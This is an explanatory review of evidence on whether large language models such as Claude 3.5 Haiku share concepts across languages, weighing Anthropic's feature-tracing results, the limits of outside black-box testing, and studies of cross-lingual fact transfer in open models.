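# Cross-lingual consistency as evidence for shared multilingual concepts in closed language models

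## The claim, the outside tests and the rival explanations

A large language model is a computer program that writes text piece by piece, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. The best-known models work in dozens of languages. Cross-lingual consistency is how often such a model gives equivalent answers to the same question in different languages, whether or not the answers are correct. Interest in it is partly practical. Much of what people know is written down in only one language, and in *ECLEKTIC*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) want speakers of languages with little presence on the web to have fair access to it. Researchers also want to know whether the model keeps one body of knowledge that all its languages draw on, or several bodies that happen to agree.

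Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) presents evidence for a core of concepts shared across languages. Anthropic makes the Claude models, so it could look inside one of them. Almost nobody else can, so other researchers have to study the same question through the model's answers.

### Features and the claim

Anthropic's evidence concerns what its researchers call features. As a model processes a sentence, it computes many intermediate numbers, its internal activity. These are hard to interpret directly because a single artificial neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a second, more interpretable network to imitate part of this activity in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The features are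 the 30 million building blocks of this second network. Each is inactive on most text and becomes active on some recurring pattern. The researchers read the passages that activate a feature and give it a label, such as "smallness".

A feature is a recurring pattern of activity that researchers extract from a model and label with a meaning. Both steps involve judgement, and Lindsey and colleagues call the notion "fuzzy". A feature is shared if it is active for the same meaning in more than one language.

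Anthropic claims that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents many concepts with the same features in English, French and Chinese, and that the proportion of features it shares between languages is more than twice that of a smaller model. Anthropic says this suggests that Claude can learn something in one language and apply it in another.

The practical reading goes beyond what Anthropic measured. Goldman and colleagues use the example of Tobias Meister, the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films, a fact that is common on the German-language web and scarce elsewhere. A model could use the same features for "actor" and "dubbing" in every language and still link Meister's name to wording that only a German question brings up. It would then share the concepts across languages but recall the fact only in German. Outside tests mostly concern facts, so a failure would not refute Anthropic's measurement,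 and a success would support a stronger claim than the measurement alone supports.

### What an outsider can see

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, which means outsiders can use it but cannot see its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) or its internal activity. They use it through a paid application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send text to the company's servers and get text back.

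Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish four kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, a tester can only choose inputs and observe outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, and white-box access opens the whole system, including its weights and activations. Outside-the-box access provides information about how the developer built the model, including its training data, methods and internal test results. External researchers studying closed models have black-box access and sometimes a little grey-box access, though the latter has been shrinking.

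Probabilities are one example. Before a model writes each token (a word or part of a word), it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Some APIs return a few of these as logarithms, called log probabilities. They would be very useful here because they could show that the right name came a close second when a model answered wrongly in Japanese. But the log probability field is always empty in the interface described in Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which lets customers call Claude with software written for OpenAI's models. According to *Reasoning*, part of the manual for a testing tool from the British government's AI institute (UK AISI), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol reject requests for log probabilities, though some of OpenAI's other models return them with reasoning switched off. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash also returned them, but a reply to J_Kvt's post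 on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, said that the 3.X models no longer do and that this was intended.

Without access to a model's probabilities, a tester has to ask the same question many times and count how often each answer appears. The tester also has little control over how the answers are sampled. On Claude 4.7 and later models, temperature, which sets how random the word choice is, must stay at its default.

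Hidden reasoning matters more, because many current models write a long working text before they answer, and in that text a model can translate a question, recall the answer in another language and translate it back. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, no setting returns the raw reasoning. Customers get either nothing or a summary written by a different model. OpenAI also hides its models' reasoning but reports how many tokens it took, so a tester can at least pick out the answers produced without reasoning. Switching reasoning off would be cleaner. A tester can still do so on Claude Sonnet 5 and, at moderate effort settings, on Claude Haiku 5.5, but not on Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol.

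Some companies also sell fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on examples that the customer supplies. A tester can use it to teach a model a new fact in one language and then ask about that fact in others, though the tester still cannot inspect the model's internals. OpenAI is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. From 7 May 2026, organisations new to fine-tuning could no longer start, and from 6 January 2027 nobody can create new jobs on the self-serve platform, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. Google still offers fine-tuning of Gemini models. One of its methods adjusts only a relatively small subset of the model's parameters, so a fact taught this way may be stored in a different place from one learned in the original training.

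Casper and colleagues doubt how much black-box testing can show, because the results depend heavily on which questions the tester thinks of asking and the tester cannot study the components of a system separately. If a company placed a translation step between the customer and the model, for example, the answers might not reveal it. Goldman and colleagues defend black-box testing, at least for studying shared knowledge, on the grounds that methods that look inside a model also have faults. Techniques for editing facts are imprecise, and internal activity is hard to interpret. Researchers outside the companies can also apply these methods only to open models, whose weights are public, so they can study the strongest commercial models only by asking them questions.

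### Three tests from outside

The simplest test is to ask a model the same question in several languages and count how often the answers match. This costs little to run, works on any model with an API, and requires no knowledge of the training data. But ignoring the training data is also a weakness, because a model can give matching answers without having a shared concept. Every major language has plenty of text about the capital of France, so a model that learned the fact separately in forty languages would look perfectly consistent.

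A transfer test is meant to remove that possibility by controlling where the knowledge came from. The source language is the one in which the model mainly or only learned a fact, and a target language is any other language in which the tester asks about it. Cross-lingual transfer occurs when the model uses knowledge from the source language to answer correctly in a target language. A tester can look for facts that seem to exist in writing in only one language, as with Tobias Meister, but this relies on a guess about the training data. The tester can instead invent a fact, fine-tune the model on it in one language and ask about it in the others. This removes most of the guesswork about where the fact came from, but it means studying an unusual kind of learning.

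The third test compares wrong answers across languages. Most factual questions have one right answer and many wrong ones, so two unconnected bodies of knowledge will often agree because both are right, but should seldom give the same wrong answer. A translation-invariant error is the same wrong answer to a question in several languages, and finding many of them suggests a common origin. That origin could be inside the model or in the training text, since people translate misconceptions too. Some wrong answers are also tempting in any language, as when a poor guesser names Sydney as the capital of Australia.

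### Six explanations for matching answers

Suppose a model correctly answers the question about Brad Pitt's German voice in both German and Japanese. This could happen in at least six ways.

In the account closest to Anthropic's, the model recalls the answer using features shared across languages. Its early layers turn the question into these features, which lead to the answer, and its last layers put the answer into the language of the question.

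The main rival explanation is that the model holds a separate copy of the fact for each language, learned from text in that language. Parallel and translated texts would give these copies the same content, so they would agree without being connected. Goldman and colleagues built their test to distinguish shared knowledge from the same information memorised several times. The explanation may differ from fact to fact. The full title of *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) distinguishes independent, shared and transferred knowledge, and one model could well contain all three.

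A third possibility is an English pivot, in which the model converts the question into an English-like internal form, recalls the answer there and converts it back. All of this happens while the model computes a single word, without writing any English. Researchers have found direct evidence of something like this in models whose internal states they can read. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) used the logit lens, which takes the state in a middle layer and reads off the word the model would produce if processing stopped there. For French, German, Dutch and Mandarin sentences, the words that carry the meaning first came out close to English. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) reports the same order for factual questions, with the English answer leading in the middle layers and the target language taking over at the very end. A pivot can therefore fail because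 the model recalls the wrong answer in English, or because it recalls the right one but fails to convert it.

Surface links are a simpler explanation. "Tobias Meister" looks the same in German, French and Indonesian, and so does "1987". If question and answer contain the same strings of letters or digits in two languages, a model can connect them without representing what they mean. Goldman and colleagues found that a common script makes transfer much easier. This doesn't rule out shared features, because common spellings could also be what causes a model to develop them.

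Translation while answering resembles the English pivot but happens in text. The model writes out a translation in its visible or hidden reasoning, or runs a web search in the source language, then answers from the result. This would produce correct Japanese answers even if the German fact were stored in a wholly German form, because the model would be working from a German version of the question.

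Lastly, the developer may have trained for the result. A company that doesn't want its model to contradict itself across languages can reward it for giving equivalent answers to translated questions. Casper and colleagues similarly warn that developers who know about a black-box test can change a model's behaviour on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Checking for such training would require outside-the-box access, which independent testers seldom have. This explanation overlaps with the first, because training a model to answer consistently might lead it to develop shared features. It is a rival only if the training changed the answers without changing recall.

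| Explanation | An observation it predicts | An observation it makes surprising |
|---|---|---|
| Shared features | A fact learned only from German text comes out right in Japanese, without any written reasoning | The model learns a new fact well in German, and its Japanese answers do not improve at all |
| Separate stores | Accuracy in each language follows the amount of text that states the fact in that language | A right answer in a language in which no text states the fact |
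| English pivot | Where the model fails in English, it fails in the other languages too | The model carries a fact from German to Japanese and cannot give it in English |
| Surface links | Transfer of names and numbers is good within one script and drops when the script changes | Transfer is just as good when the answer is an ordinary word that differs in both spelling and script |
| Translation while answering | Accuracy in the target language rises when the model may reason or search | Accuracy is the same with reasoning and search switched off |
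| Training for consistency | Answers agree on the kinds of question used in that training and diverge on unfamiliar kinds | A fact added after that training, in one language, appears at once in the others |

The shared-feature and English-pivot explanations can both be partly true. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses multilingual features, especially in its middle layers, but that English is privileged, in that many of these features connect more strongly to English output words than to words in other languages. They describe English as the default output of a multilingual representation. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that models retrained on different proportions of English and other languages developed shared representations even when English was absent or no language dominated. Shared representations therefore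 do not depend on English, though they may well be biased toward it in a model trained mostly on English text.

The table therefore describes a strict pivot, in which recall has to pass through English. In a looser version, the shared representation is merely closer to English than to Japanese. This version predicts almost the same answers as shared features do, so questions through an API are unlikely to distinguish the two. The difference hardly matters for Anthropic's practical reading, since either way what the model learns in one language is available in another. But it does matter for the claim about concepts, because a concept shaped by English may fit other languages badly.

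### Weighing a result

Most of the six explanations predict that a good model will give matching, correct answers to common questions. Such answers are consistent with shared features but support that explanation only very weakly, because a result favours an explanation only as far as it is more probable under that explanation than under its rivals. Statisticians call the ratio of the two probabilities the likelihood ratio.

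Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Asked in Japanese for the capital of France, a model with shared features might be right 98 per cent of the time and a model with separate stores 95 per cent. A right answer then has a likelihood ratio of 98 to 95, or about 1.03, and would move someone who gave the two explanations even odds only to 51 per cent for shared features. For the question about the German dubbing actor, a model with shared features might be right in Japanese 60 per cent of the time and a model with separate stores 10 per cent, since a few Japanese fan pages may contain the answer. A right answer then has a likelihood ratio of 6 and moves even odds to 86 per cent for shared features. A wrong answer has a probability of 40 per cent with shared features and 90 per cent with separate stores, so it favours separate stores by 2.25 to 1.

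The ratio always compares two explanations. If an English pivot and shared features both give a 60 per cent chance of success on the German fact, the ratio is 1, and a right answer is not evidence for one over the other.

The ratios for individual questions can be multiplied only if the results are independent, and one mistaken assumption about the training data could invalidate all of them together. For ten German facts answered correctly in Japanese, multiplying gives 6 to the tenth power, or about 60 million to one, a figure nobody should believe. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the developer had machine-translated the relevant German pages into Japanese, and separate stores would in that case succeed as often as shared features, the ratio for the whole batch cannot exceed 20 to 1, however many questions the tester adds.

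## Anthropic's measurement of shared features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic based its March 2025 claim on two kinds of evidence. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a few short, easy prompts in English, French and Chinese, and checked their account by altering the model's internal activity. This tracing shows what particular features do, but only on those prompts. They also counted how many features were active in both a paragraph and its translation, over a varied set of paragraphs. The count covers a much wider range of text but doesn't show what the features do.

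### The opposite of "small"

In the main example, the English prompt is *The opposite of "small" is "*, with the quotation mark left open so that the answer has to come next. The French and Chinese prompts are the same but use *petit* and 小. Haiku answers "large", *grand* and 大. This design rules out translation while answering, because the model can't write anything before its answer. Surface links are also unlikely, because the three words for "small" look nothing alike.

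The researchers drew an attribution graph for each prompt. Its nodes are features active on that prompt, and its arrows are estimates of how strongly one feature affects another or the next word. The graph describes the interpretable network that imitates Haiku, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku itself. The full graph is far too large to read, so the researchers pruned the features with little influence on the answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports that pruning typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour that the graph explains. Lindsey and colleagues then grouped features with related meanings by hand.

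In all three graphs, the computation has an operation (find the opposite), an operand (small) and a language. Features for smallness and oppositeness activate features for largeness, and these respond to the same meaning in many languages. Other features detect the language of the prompt, for instance by responding to an opening quotation mark in French text, and steer the output towards a word in that language. The French graph also shows how Haiku gets from spelling to meaning. Haiku processes *contraire* as two fragments, "contr" and "aire", and combines them to activate abstract features that are not specific to French.

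The graphs show shared features before and after the model turns "small" into "large", but not how it makes that change. Oppositeness seems to produce the change by altering attention, the mechanism through which a model moves information between positions in a text. The method takes attention patterns as given and cannot explain them, a weakness that Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge.

The groups labelled multilingual contain 27 features. Twenty were active on all three prompts, but only 10 influenced the answer enough in every language to appear in all three pruned graphs. Neither number estimates how much of Haiku is shared, because the 27 come from groups that already looked multilingual and the count leaves out the language-specific features. The lower number is more relevant to recall, since a feature can be active without affecting the answer. But it also depends on where the researchers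 set the cutoff, so a feature that narrowly survives pruning in French and narrowly fails to in Chinese counts as unshared.

### Changing one part at a time

The imitation network might get the right answer by a different route from the original, so the researchers also intervened in Haiku itself. They suppressed one group of features, activated another group that they had found on a different prompt, and looked at the next word. For the operation and the operand, the new features always came from an English prompt, whichever language they were testing. Lindsey and colleagues obtained these answers:

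| Part changed | Strength | English prompt | French prompt | Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation: opposite to synonym | opposite −5×, synonym +6× | "little" | *minuscule* | the Chinese for "tiny" |
| Operand: small to hot | small −0.5×, hot +1.5× | "cold" | *froid* | the Chinese for "cold" |
| Output language | old language −5×, new language +6× | 大 | "big" | *grand* |

The strengths are multiples of a feature's activity on the prompt where it normally occurs, and a negative multiple pushes the feature below zero.

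When features for "hot" from an English sentence replaced those for *petit* in a French one, Haiku wrote *froid*. This would be hard to explain if the model processed French adjectives separately, so the interventions are strong evidence against separate stores of concepts for each language, at least for this kind of question. They are much weaker evidence against an English pivot. If Haiku converted *petit* into an English-like form before finding its opposite, replacing that form with an English-like "hot" would also produce *froid*.

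In the operation test, the synonym features began to prevail only at about four times their normal activity, and the answers in the table come from six times. Results that far outside the model's usual range may reveal little about how it normally works. However, the threshold was much the same in all three languages. If the synonym features were really English features that were harder to use in Chinese, the Chinese prompt should have needed a higher level of activity than the English one. The operand test also worked at only 1.5 times normal activity.

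Another experiment in the same paper suggests a further reason for the high strength. Haiku answers Austin when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Replacing its "Texas" features with "California" features at twice their normal strength changed the answer to Sacramento, but "China" or "Byzantine Empire" features had to be set to eight times their normal strength to change the answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features for places outside the United States fit less naturally into a computation about American states. Synonym features may likewise be a poor fit for a prompt that asks for an opposite, in any language.

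Lindsey and colleagues found similar sharing in three more prompts, about the colour of eggplants, the capital of Peru and the chemical symbol for gold. Small sets of features active in every language carried 10 to 58 per cent of the paths through the graph, though they made up only 0.8 to 2.6 per cent of its nodes. The method worked on these prompts, but the researchers estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they describe their published cases as a biased sample.

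### Feature overlap in whole paragraphs

To see whether the sharing was general, the researchers collected paragraphs on diverse topics and had Claude translate each one into French and Chinese. They ran every version through the model and recorded which features were active anywhere in the text. For each paragraph, pair of languages and model layer, they calculated the feature overlap by dividing the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. As a baseline, they made the same calculation for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages, because some features, such as those that track position in a text, would be active in almost any pair.

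Suppose, with invented counts, that an English paragraph activates 1,000 features in one middle layer and its Chinese translation also activates 1,000, of which 400 are the same. Together the two texts activate 1,000 + 1,000 − 400 = 1,600 different features, so the overlap is 400/1,600, or 25 per cent. This means that 40 per cent of the features active in each version are also active in the other. If an unrelated Chinese paragraph also activates 1,000 features and shares 150 with the English one, the overlap is 150/1,850, or about 8 per cent. The difference of 17 percentage points is attributable to the content that the English paragraph and its translation share.

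Overlap was low in the first and last layers and highest in the middle, which fits the shared-feature explanation. But the vertical axis of the published graph is marked only up to 0.3, so even in the middle layers, most of the features active in either version of a paragraph were active in only one. Haiku therefore has a good deal of language-specific activity at every depth, and Anthropic is right to say only that Claude "sometimes" thinks in a conceptual space shared between languages in its announcement.

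Two aspects of the method could distort the overlap in opposite directions. Machine translations tend to keep the sentence structure of the original, so Claude's translations may resemble their sources more closely than texts by French or Chinese writers on the same subject would, which could inflate the overlap. The method can also split one concept into several features. If it extracted one feature for smallness in English text and another for smallness in Chinese text, the count would show no overlap, even if both did the same job in the model. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues regard the generalisation they detect as only a lower bound.

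In *Circuits Updates*, a collection of informal notes from Anthropic's interpretability team, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) report that overlap also depends on text length, rising as passages get longer. This could have undermined the original result, because longer texts give weak or irrelevant features more opportunities to become active, and these features might account for much of the overlap. Another possible explanation, which would not undermine the result, is that the model builds a fuller representation of the content as it processes more text.

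Jermyn and Gurnee tested this by measuring the overlap between the first sentences of paired English and French paragraphs, then between their last sentences. Last sentences are no longer than first ones on average, so irrelevant activity should affect both equally. The last sentences overlapped more than the first in paired paragraphs, but less in unrelated ones. Both results make sense if context makes the model's representation more specific to the text's subject, so that translations grow more alike and unrelated texts less so. Jermyn and Gurnee ask readers to treat these notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, and they checked only English and French. If context does have this effect, the overlap may be lower for a short factual question, which is what outside testers normally ask, than for whole paragraphs.

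### "More than twice the proportion"

The "more than twice" ratio comes from the announcement, where Anthropic also wrote that shared circuitry increases with model scale. The paper's multilingual section doesn't give this ratio. Lindsey and colleagues write only that Haiku generalises more than the smaller model, with an especially notable improvement for English–Chinese and French–Chinese. Their figure plots overlap by layer for each language pair. Both models share more features for English–French than for the other two pairs, and the gap between the models is smaller.

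So no single ratio describes the whole figure. "More than twice" most plausibly refers to the middle layers of a pair that includes Chinese, though the announcement specifies neither the layer nor the languages. The ratio also depends on which quantity one compares. The table below adds an invented smaller model to the earlier example, again with 1,000 active features in each text:

| Quantity | Larger model | Smaller model | Ratio |
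|---|---|---|---|
| Features active in both a paragraph and its translation | 400 | 200 | 2.0 |
| Feature overlap | 25.0% | 11.1% | 2.25 |
| Feature overlap for unrelated paragraphs | 8.1% | 5.3% | 1.5 |
| Overlap above the baseline | 16.9 points | 5.8 points | 2.9 |

The same set of counts supports "exactly twice", "more than twice" and "nearly three times". The difference is in the same direction in all three cases, which matters more here than its exact size.

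It is much less certain that scale causes the difference. The comparison covers only two models, Haiku and an 18-layer research model, which is too few to establish a trend, and the models may differ in more than size. If the smaller one was trained on less Chinese, for example, it would represent Chinese text poorly and so share fewer features between Chinese and English. This would also explain why the gap is largest for the pairs that include Chinese. The overlap figures also fit another explanation, that a small model connects English and French partly through their common spellings, while a larger one relies more on meaning and can therefore connect Chinese as well.

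The sets of extracted features may also differ in size, since Ameisen and colleagues extracted up to 30 million features from Haiku and up to 10 million from the 18-layer model. It's hard to tell which way this would bias the comparison. A larger set might split concepts more finely, perhaps by language, which would lower Haiku's overlap and make the true difference bigger than the measured one. Or it might contain rarer and more abstract features that a smaller set misses, which would raise Haiku's overlap. A convincing test of scale would need comparable feature sets from several models of different sizes, trained on the same mixture of languages.

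Outsiders cannot run that test or repeat the original one on Claude, but they can use the method on open models. Ameisen and colleagues published guidance for building the imitation network, and *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* describes work outside Anthropic that uses the same kind of tool.

### English as the default output

Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku's multilingual features connect more strongly to English output words, and also that the model produces English and other languages by somewhat different routes. To write *grand*, it relies more heavily on features that specifically promote the French word for "large". In the English prompt, the features that register an English quotation mark have only a weak and mixed direct effect on the English word. They work mainly by suppressing features that would otherwise hold back "large"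 in English and promote its equivalents in other languages, which lets the shared features' existing preference for English prevail.

Later evidence from Anthropic suggests a larger role for English. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, mainly studies Claude Sonnet 4.5 and uses a different tool, the Jacobian lens. The lens estimates which words an internal state makes the model more likely to write, now or later, averaged over a thousand varied texts. The researchers again asked for the opposite of 小 in Chinese. In the intermediate layers, the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer, as well as the word "Chinese". When the researchers swapped the internal directions for "big" and "bigger" for those of "long" and "longer", the model's answer changed from 大 to 长, the Chinese for "long". They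 concluded that the model "in some sense 'thinks in English'" in its intermediate layers and separately represents which language to translate into.

This finding may be compatible with the "genuinely multilingual features" of 2025, even though it seems to weaken that claim. The lens can describe an internal state only with single tokens from the model's vocabulary, so a shared concept of bigness would have to appear as a word in some language, usually English in a model whose default output is English. Exchanging the direction labelled "big" would then change the Chinese answer whether the direction stood for the English word or for the concept. The experiment does show that whatever the lens labels "big" helps to determine the Chinese answer, which reading the intermediate layers alone could not show. However, it covers only one prompt and adds nothing to the comparison of large and small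 models.

### Active features and used features

Anthropic's practical reading requires the model to use shared features when it recalls a fact, but feature overlap only measures whether a feature was active somewhere in a paragraph. In the vocabulary example, 10 of the 20 features active on all three prompts were missing from at least one pruned graph, which gives some idea of how much activity and use can differ.

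Another experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* makes the same point more directly. The researchers gave the model eight short passages, each in a language that the text never named, and asked it to name the language, answer a question that depended on it (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), continue the passage, or detect whether the passage switched language partway through. The lens showed the language's name about equally often in all four tasks. The researchers then replaced the representation of that language with the one for another language, and found that the model depended on it in only two of the tasks. With Spanish changed to French, the model called the passage French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence in the Spanish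 text.

The traced prompts come closer to testing recall than the paragraph counts do, because the researchers followed shared features all the way to the answer for the capital of Peru and the symbol for gold. But both facts, like the capital of France, are common knowledge in all three languages. Haiku could have learned each fact separately in each language and merged the copies during training, so even a fully shared route to "Lima" doesn't show that Haiku could have learned the fact from text in one language and answered in another.

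## Open models in which shared features and behaviour can both be inspected

Nobody outside Anthropic can check whether Claude recalls facts better where its features overlap more across languages. With an open model, researchers can measure both the overlap and the model's answers. They can also train small models from scratch and choose the training text in each language, so they know where every fact came from.

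### Training on controlled mixtures of languages

For *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues trained four 12-layer models of about 178 million parameters on web text in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up between 20 and 90 per cent of the text across these models, and the other four languages shared the rest equally. They also trained four smaller, 4-layer models on simple stories translated into all five languages. They built the tokenizers from equal amounts of text in each language so that differences between the models would come from the training mixture. They then trained imitation networks like Anthropic's to extract features.

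For each feature, they calculated the share of its activity in each language and the entropy of those shares, H = −Σ p log p. A feature active only in French scores 0. One whose activity is split equally between English and German scores log 2, about 0.69, and one split equally among all five languages scores log 5, about 1.61. Unlike feature overlap, this measure doesn't require translated paragraphs, but a feature for commas could score as high as one for the concept of smallness.

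In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the first layers, rose sharply in the middle and fell towards the output, whatever the mixture. An existing Llama model from Meta with about a billion parameters showed the same pattern. Attribution graphs showed multilingual clusters of features in the middle layers that contributed to particular answers, which is some evidence that commas were not responsible for the pattern. Determiners such as "the" stayed largely language-specific. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) likewise found that features that respond to toxic text were shared most clearly in the middle layers, though some pairs of languages shared far more than others.

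The first version of the paper, from November 2025, called the shared representation a "pivot language", meaning a form common to all the languages rather than English. The researchers argued that it emerges whether or not English dominates the training data. The third version, from February 2026, adds the model trained without any English. That model also has shared representations, which makes the argument much stronger, since even the most balanced of the original mixtures was one-fifth English.

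English still had some influence. The overlap between the other languages' features and the English ones rose from 77 to 84 per cent as the proportion of English in training increased. But the other languages overlapped with one another by 89 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are connected only through English.

A small set of features in the last layers partly determines which language the model writes in. Some of these features are active on more than half of all tokens in their language. Harrasse and colleagues set one language's features to zero and added another's, using activity recorded on a translated prompt. This moved the equivalent word in the new language well up the model's ranking of possible next words. To move it to first place, they usually had to change other features too or search for the right strength for the intervention, so these features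 are only part of the mechanism.

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, searched for language-specific features in Llama 3.2 1B using text in 15 languages. They found 540 features, out of about two million, that were frequently active in one language and much less active in any other. Most were in the middle to late layers. Suppressing a language's features made the model worse at predicting text in that language and had relatively little effect on the others. A model can evidently share features across languages in its middle layers and still depend on language-specific features near the output.

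These experiments provide little evidence about whether facts transfer between languages. The model trained on 90 per cent English text predicted Arabic text fairly well, but predicting Arabic mostly requires knowledge of the language. A test of transfer needs facts that appear in only one language in the model's training data.

### Facts learned in one of two languages

Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind built such a test in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, using models of about two million parameters and two artificial languages. They trained the models on facts about the city or year in which invented people were born or died. Each "language" was a set of sentence templates made of random tokens, and the two languages shared no tokens except the names, cities and years. Some facts appeared in both languages and the rest in only one. The researchers tested each single-language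 fact with an unused template from the same language, then with templates from the other.

All the models scored above 99 per cent on the facts in the training language, but their accuracy in the other language ranged from 40 to 100 per cent. One model made no errors on years or cities in the training language, but in the other language it got every year right and some of the cities wrong.

To compare this with the models' internal states, Blum and colleagues recorded each model's state just before the answer and calculated a unification score. They divided the average similarity between statements of the same fact in different languages by the average similarity between statements of it in the same language. For example, invented similarities of 0.6 and 0.8 would give a score of 0.75. Across training runs, the score correlated at 0.97 with accuracy in the other language. A version based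 on how each example would change the model's weights correlated at 0.94.

A high score alone does not show that a model has learned anything. Before training, the score is already about 1, because the model's states vary no more between languages than within them. The researchers therefore multiplied the score by accuracy in the original language when choosing among stages of training.

Models that transferred badly went through an early phase in which their internal states grouped sentences more by language than by meaning. Blum and colleagues attribute this to how easy the language of the training text is to recognise and how much that language reveals about the answer, as when Spanish text mentions Spanish cities more often than German text does.

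The researchers tested each property by changing it. In one experiment, they added the same new facts to two copies of the training data. They distributed the facts so that each city or year became equally common in both languages in one copy, while existing differences grew in the other. Transfer was consistently worse when the differences grew, and reducing them improved transfer even when no fact appeared in both languages. In another experiment, the models processed text letter by letter, which makes a language harder to recognise. Transfer improved, then declined again when the researchers put one language in capitals.

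Transfer in behaviour followed internal sharing, but that doesn't quite prove that the sharing caused it. Blum and colleagues changed the training data, which altered both, and did not change the internal representation while keeping the data fixed. The proportion of facts stated in both languages also correlated strongly with transfer, so it may account for some of the 0.97 correlation. Two results support a causal reading. The score early in training predicted how well the finished model would transfer, and choosing models by their score worked about as well as testing them on a small set of cross-language questions.

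The failures may matter more than the successes for the wider question, because they show that models with the same design, trained on the same facts, can end up with either joint or separate representations. Every answer in the experiment had the same spelling in both languages, so no model had to convert a recalled answer into another language's word, a difficulty that real models face.

### Correct recall and wrong answers

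Two studies of ordinary language models examined that conversion. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) assembled 2,619 facts in 17 languages and asked Llama 2 7B and BLOOM-560M about them, each in the languages it supports. English made up 89.7 per cent of Llama 2's training data and 31.3 per cent of BLOOM's. The researchers used the logit lens to track the rank of the correct answer through the layers, both in the language of the question and in English.

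Similarity between the model's states for a question in English and in another language peaked at around 0.8 in the middle layers. Wang and colleagues also compared questions that differed only in their subject (the capitals of Canada and Spain) and questions that differed in the relation too (Canada's capital and Spain's official language). In both models, similarity between questions with different relations fell first, at about layer 9. Similarity between questions that differed only in subject began to fall later, from layer 12 in Llama 2. So the states first came to represent the kind of fact the question was about, then the specific answer, and stayed alike across languages throughout. From layer 28, Llama 2 moved towards the language of the question.

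Many mistakes arose in this last step. When asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, Llama 2 had "Ottawa" in its middle layers but answered with the Chinese for "Toronto". To correct such mistakes, the researchers replaced the last layers with a simple linear calculation, fitted for each language to questions the model had answered correctly. Average accuracy rose from 71.47 to 76.08 per cent in Llama 2 and from 43.24 to 51.67 per cent in BLOOM. The test included the questions used for fitting, which the model already answered correctly, so they cannot have produced the gain, though they may have hidden some losses. The original last layers were therefore producing wrong answers when the correct ones could be recovered from earlier layers.

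*Paths Not Taken*, by Lu, Zhang and colleagues, also found failures earlier in the process. The researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B about 477 facts in English and five other languages. In the other five languages, the model answered 21.3 per cent of questions correctly. In 21.7 per cent of the wrong answers, the correct English answer ranked first around layer 21, but the model failed to convert it into the language of the question. In the other 78.3 per cent, the correct English answer never ranked first.

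The difference between the two studies probably comes largely from which mistakes they counted. Wang and colleagues concentrated on questions the model answered correctly in English, which excluded most facts it didn't know. Lu and colleagues counted every wrong answer in other languages, including any to questions the model would also have got wrong in English. Their 78.3 per cent therefore combines cases where the model didn't know the fact with cases where it knew the fact but failed to retrieve it.

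They did find evidence of the latter. In English, the word for the relation, such as "religion", ranked first by layer 16 for 43.3 per cent of prompts, compared with 32.7 per cent in other languages. Adding a fixed pattern of activity near the start of the model, averaged from prompts with five worked examples, raised that rate and improved recall. A second fixed pattern, the average difference between the model's states when translating and when recalling facts, helped with conversion. When the model had found the English answer, adding this pattern raised the proportion of correct final answers from 39.56 to 67.74 per cent. Using both patterns increased overall accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points, and by 37.6 points in the weakest language.

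Neither pattern contained the answer to any particular question, so the model must already have had much of the knowledge it seemed to lack. An outsider can attempt something similar on a closed model by putting worked examples in the prompt. Including five of them improved recall even more than adding the patterns did. If a few unrelated Japanese examples greatly improve a model's Japanese answers, its earlier mistakes were poor evidence that it lacked the facts. The examples might also help by showing the expected form of an answer, and a tester would have to rule that out.

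A model can therefore share features, recall the right fact through them and still give different answers in two languages. Inconsistency does not refute Anthropic's claim about shared concepts, though it counts against the practical reading. The pattern of failures can help show whether the model failed to convert a recalled fact into the output language or stored facts separately for each language. Conversion errors should affect only some answers, and should be less common where the answer is a number or has the same spelling in both languages. If a model learned fifty facts perfectly in German and could give none of them in Japanese, separate stores would be the better explanation, unless its Japanese was so poor that it also failed on familiar facts.

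### English as an internal language

Both studies used the logit lens to read the model's internal states and often found English there. Wang and colleagues credit this observation to Wendler and colleagues, who in 2024 gave Llama 2 translation and fill-in-the-blank tasks and concluded that it uses English as a pivot. That same year, Dumas and colleagues presented evidence that Llama 2 processes a concept and its language independently. Schut and colleagues later supported the view that English serves as a pivot with evidence from several languages.

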